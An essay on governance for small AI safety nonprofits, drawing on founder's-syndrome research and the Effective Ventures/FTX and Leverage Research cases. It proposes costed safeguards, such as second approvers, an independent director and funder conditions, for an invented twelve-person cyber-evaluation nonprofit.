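A safety nonprofit with five to thirty staff can't copy most of a large lab's safeguards. It has no shareholders who could replace the directors, and it can't afford internal auditors. Its directors are volunteers and often friends of the founder. One or two funders may pay for nearly everything because they trust the founder. Staff who object may need the founder's reference for their next job.

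### Directors who don't know what their job is

In 2022 and 2023, Cathy Barr and Susanna Kislenko interviewed 34 founders and board members of founder-led organizations. Barr works for Imagine Canada, which sets standards for charities, and Kislenko studies founders at the University of Oxford. They started the research after a scandal at WE Charity, a large Canadian charity, led them to ask why its board had not stepped in. They described the results in The Philanthropist in November 2025.

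They told PANL Perspectives that their main finding was that directors did not know their responsibilities. Some were on their first board, and others had never been trained. Barr said that founders sometimes keep directors uninformed on purpose. Even directors who know their duties may hesitate, because most are volunteers who didn't join to fight the founder.

Barr and Kislenko list nine signs of founder's syndrome. Four are hard to avoid in a team of ten: the organization's identity depends on the founder, the founder makes all the decisions, the founder struggles to delegate, and a lack of staff and systems limits growth. The other five are more informative: staff turnover is high, information doesn't circulate, the founder undermines people who might share the attention, only people who agree with the founder stay close, and the founder avoids planning for a successor.

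Turnover is hard to interpret in a small team. If each of twelve employees has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year, three or more will leave in about one year in four by chance. A director should ask the people who left why they did.

Barr and Kislenko advise boards to find out who really makes decisions, encourage dissent, spread management among several people and recruit directors who are not already devoted to the founder's vision. The researchers did not compare boards' results, so the interviews can't show that following this advice helps. But if directors don't know their duties, a few hours of training is an inexpensive first step.

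### Power without time or accountability

In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky explains why even well-meaning directors do little. He helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and was on four other boards when he wrote the essay. He argues that whoever is in charge of something should have the power to do it, enough time, a clear responsibility and some consequence for failure. Nonprofit directors have complete power but meet only every few months. They often know little about the organization and aren't sure which of them should do what, and usually only the other directors can dismiss them.

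In *Who sets my org's agenda*, the head of ALTER, a small nonprofit, writes that in his experience most boards either interfere in everything or approve whatever the chief executive suggests. He describes a milder version of the second problem at one meeting, where the directors paid attention and gave real feedback but only reacted to plans he had already made.

Karnofsky thinks directors should concentrate on judging the chief executive, watching for irreversible risks, protecting the board's own powers and choosing its members. On everything else, they should offer advice and stay out of the way. He judges directors by whether they would have the chief executive replaced if, and only if, the mission required it. He also recommends scheduling closed sessions in advance, since asking for one seems like a complaint.

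He gives no real examples, so this is one experienced person's opinion, but it fits what Barr and Kislenko heard.

Karnofsky would not ask a year-old nonprofit with three employees to put much effort into its board. He suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if the directors paid no attention. If the answer is a modest amount of wasted money, a board of two or three people the founder trusts is enough, preferably people who would dismiss the founder if they had to. Such a board might be enough for a group that writes policy briefings, but not for one that stores working attack methods, however small its budget.

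### Effective Ventures and FTX

Effective Ventures illustrates the risk of having directors who are too close to a donor. It consisted of a British charity and an American one, which by late 2022 housed about a dozen projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The projects' combined budget exceeded $100 million, but neither charity had a chief executive, so unpaid directors made the main decisions.

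The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the British charity's donors, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. A court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The charity was holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of the charity's trustees, Nick Beckstead, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another, Will MacAskill, was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund.

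The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry that December. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that it had been unclear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The charity had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew.

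The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They set the FTX money aside, kept the two trustees connected to FTX out of bankruptcy discussions, and later returned about $4.2 million.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". The Commission did not use that phrase, and its report also describes weaknesses in the charity's governance. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the charity's statement could miss how exposed it had been.

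In 2022, some Effective Ventures projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023, calls this a clear mistake in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*.

People in the effective altruism movement, to which Effective Ventures belonged, also disagreed over whether the charity should investigate further. The law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, but the charity did not publish the details, and some people wanted a public inquiry. Robinson argued that the people who knew most had little reason to cooperate, and that an investigator who promised them confidentiality could not publish enough to convince anyone. He may be right about the difficulty, but outsiders still can't check Mintz's conclusion, just as they can't check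 WilmerHale's at OpenAI.

Both charities hired chief executives and more finance and legal staff, and over time all their directors were replaced. Candidates for the new boards had to declare conflicts, and the charities sought references from people the candidates had not chosen. The boards also decided to turn the projects into independent organizations.

Some of these changes would have helped in 2022. Declaring conflicts of interest would have forced the trustees to settle who was acting for whom. A ban on spending promised money before it arrived would have reduced the shortfall when FTX collapsed. If each project had been a separate organization, a claim over one project's donor would not have threatened the other projects.

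The charities now look into anyone likely to give more than $50,000, but Robinson doubts that this would have exposed FTX, because their checking tool relies mainly on misconduct that others have already reported. An independent director could have asked what the projects would do if FTX's money stopped, which requires no knowledge of cryptocurrency, though the director would probably not have detected the fraud either.

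### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an American nonprofit that studied psychology in the hope of making people far more capable. Its main founder, Geoff Anders, led it and several related groups, which together had almost 45 members at their peak. The groups broke up in 2019, and a much smaller organization kept the Leverage name. Leverage is relevant to AI safety nonprofits because its members also thought the world's future might depend on their work.

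*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* is an anonymous 2021 post by someone who had several friends in the group but had not been an employee. According to the post, perhaps half the members lived in a building that Leverage ran, and members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything. Paid members had psychological sessions with a "trainer" who also evaluated their work. The author knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought the project had been deeply worthwhile.

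Former Leverage staff also disagreed, and *Research deprioritizing external communication* (Kaufman, 2022) lists their accounts. Critics of Leverage often cite the one by Zoe Curzi, a former researcher. Another former employee wrote anonymously that the 2021 post "really mismatched" their own experience. Cathleen, the former head of operations, defended the research but wrote that the breakup and the conflict before it had been very bad for people who relied on the group for friends, income and reputation.

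Leverage then held its own inquiry, which is summarized in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*. A board member of Paradigm, a company in the same group, led the inquiry, contacting 45 current and former members and interviewing 15. Almost all of them described their experience as positive overall, though most also mentioned very difficult periods. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences.

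The inquiry is better evidence that many members had a good experience than that only a few had a bad one. Two-thirds of those contacted were not interviewed, and people who felt harmed had the least reason to confide in someone from a sister company. Even the inquiry's own figure, 7 to 12 percent of members, is high for a workplace.

Kaufman thinks the main problem was a lack of outside feedback. After critics received an early theory poorly, Leverage mostly stopped publishing and came to think that outsiders couldn't judge its work. As a result, it couldn't tell whether its discoveries were new or useful. Leverage disagreed. Kaufman and Anders bet $100, to go to charity, on whether any paper based mainly on the early research would have at least 100 outside citations by October 2032.

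One reader objected that researchers who must keep reporting to others will choose safe, incremental projects. This is a fair objection to monthly publication but not to a yearly review. Some AI safety findings are too dangerous to publish, but two outside experts could read them in confidence.

Leverage might have learned earlier from an outside review that its research was not convincing. Staff would also have benefited from a director with no ties to Anders or Paradigm, a therapist who was not their manager, and a confidentiality agreement limited to specific dangerous information. A second internal approver would have helped less, since that person would probably have shared the group's assumptions. A list of financial conflicts of interest or a second signatory on the bank account would have made almost no difference.

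### A minimum set for twelve people

Marram is an invented nonprofit with twelve staff, a budget of $2 million and five directors. It tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, and some of its test material would be useful to attackers. The founder, Paul Renner, is executive director and sits on the board with two old friends, a former colleague, and a retired accountant. One foundation provides $1.2 million a year, largely because it trusts him.

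The table ranks six safeguards by how much permanent harm each might prevent relative to the effort it takes. The figures are rough estimates for the first year.

| Rank | Safeguard | Hours | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A second person who can halt work, withdraw a release and make payments | 12 | $500 |
| 2 | A second approval before Marram releases anything dangerous or relaxes a safety rule | 40 | $0 |
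| 3 | An independent director whom staff can contact directly | 70 | $2,000 |
| 4 | A yearly review of the founder | 25 | $0 |
| 5 | Conflict declarations, and a ban on spending money that has not arrived | 10 | $1,000 |
| 6 | A yearly review of the research by two outside experts | 25 | $6,000 |
| | Total | 182 | $9,500 |

Marram's twelve full-time staff work about 21,600 hours a year, so each hour costs Marram about $93. Directors would do roughly half of the 182 hours of work unpaid, but even if Marram paid for all of it at that rate, the whole set of safeguards would cost about $26,000, or 1.3 percent of its budget. If the true figures were double these estimates, the cost would still be below 3 percent.

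If Marram can manage only two safeguards this year, it should choose the first two. They take 52 hours and directly protect people outside the organization. The second approver has to read the original evidence, which takes about four hours for each of ten decisions.

Everyone at Marram reports to Renner, so the approver should come from another nonprofit and sign a confidentiality agreement. If two nonprofits review each other, each has a reason to be lenient. Three can avoid this if the first reviews the second, the second reviews the third and the third reviews the first. They may still be lenient because they all work in one small field, so the independent director should read a few approvals each year.

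The independent director should replace one of Renner's friends instead of taking a sixth seat. Renner and both friends ought to leave the room when the board discusses his performance, which now leaves only two directors but would leave three after the replacement. The estimate of 70 hours consists of 30 to find and check the new director, 16 for meetings and 24 for talking to staff. The money pays for training the whole board in its duties.

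One director has only one vote, but can demand documents, put a subject on the agenda and hear what staff won't tell Renner. The director could also offer references to staff who have objected to a decision. This would only partly protect them, because another employer may still phone Renner.

For the yearly review, a director other than Renner's remaining friend should interview eight staff and two people from outside organizations. Karnofsky warns that staff often hold back even when a director promises anonymity, but he still finds such reviews useful. Because the organization has twelve staff, the reviewer should report a concern only if at least two people raised it or it involves a serious danger.

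The outside research review ranks last because Marram already gets some feedback from the labs whose models it tests. A group that publishes little and has no such partners, as was true of Leverage, should rank it third.

Marram can wait to adopt term limits, although founder-led nonprofits in the Colorado survey were less likely to have them. It needs one good new director first. Marram probably could not afford a major investigation after something goes wrong. The legal fees for Mintz's investigation and related work at Effective Ventures came to more than $750,000, over a third of Marram's budget. This is a good reason for Marram to keep written records of its safety decisions, which cost almost nothing.

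### What a funder can ask for

Karnofsky says the board is the only body at a nonprofit that can hold its chief executive to the mission. A reader on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, points out that large funders of small organizations also have enormous power and often investigate thoroughly. Marram's foundation could probably get any of the six safeguards by asking for it before renewing the grant.

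A founder can satisfy most conditions on paper, so the foundation should ask for evidence that each one works:

| Condition | Evidence to ask for | How a founder could evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent director within six months | Who suggested the director, and a list of the director's ties to the founder | Suggest a friend's friend |
| A yearly review of the founder | The date, how many staff took part and what the board decided | Choose which staff take part |
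| A succession plan | The results of a one-day rehearsal | Write a plan and never use it |

The foundation should not ask what individual staff said in the review, or staff will say less. It should also add the $26,000 to its grant so that Marram does not have to take the money from research.

Some organizations should close when their founder leaves. According to the same reply, if a nonprofit is built around one person's mission, the realistic alternative to keeping the founder may be a "zombie org that probably dies shortly". In that case, the succession plan can be a plan for closing. At Marram, the plan would specify who destroys or takes over the dangerous test material, who tells the labs and where the remaining money goes.

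### When the funder has too much power

One objection to these conditions is that they replace a dominant founder with a dominant funder. Renner works on the problem every day, but a program officer may know less, have views about which research should succeed, or have friends at the labs that Marram tests. Karnofsky thinks major funders can make good directors because they care about the mission and are ready for difficult conversations. But a funder on the board can both vote as a director and threaten to withdraw funding, and Effective Ventures found that it can be unclear which role such a person is playing.

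The foundation can already close Marram by not renewing its grant, so refusing all conditions would not solve this problem. Written conditions can make that power more predictable, provided they concern how Marram makes decisions and not what its research concludes. For example, the foundation could require a second approval before a release, but it should have no say in whether Marram publishes a particular report. Someone else, such as the two other nonprofits in the review ring, should choose the independent director.

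Marram is also less vulnerable if it has time to find other money. It spends about $167,000 a month, of which the foundation provides $100,000. If the foundation leaves, a $500,000 reserve would replace its share for five months. If the foundation also promises a final grant of $600,000 whenever it stops funding Marram, that becomes eleven months, long enough for Marram to refuse an unreasonable demand and look for another funder.

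If the foundation supports twenty safety nonprofits and recommends the same three people as independent directors, much of the field will depend on its judgment about those three. Each board might look independent of its founder, but a mistake the three directors share could affect all twenty nonprofits. The foundation can reduce this risk by limiting how many of its grantees' boards any one person joins and publishing a list of who sits on which boards.
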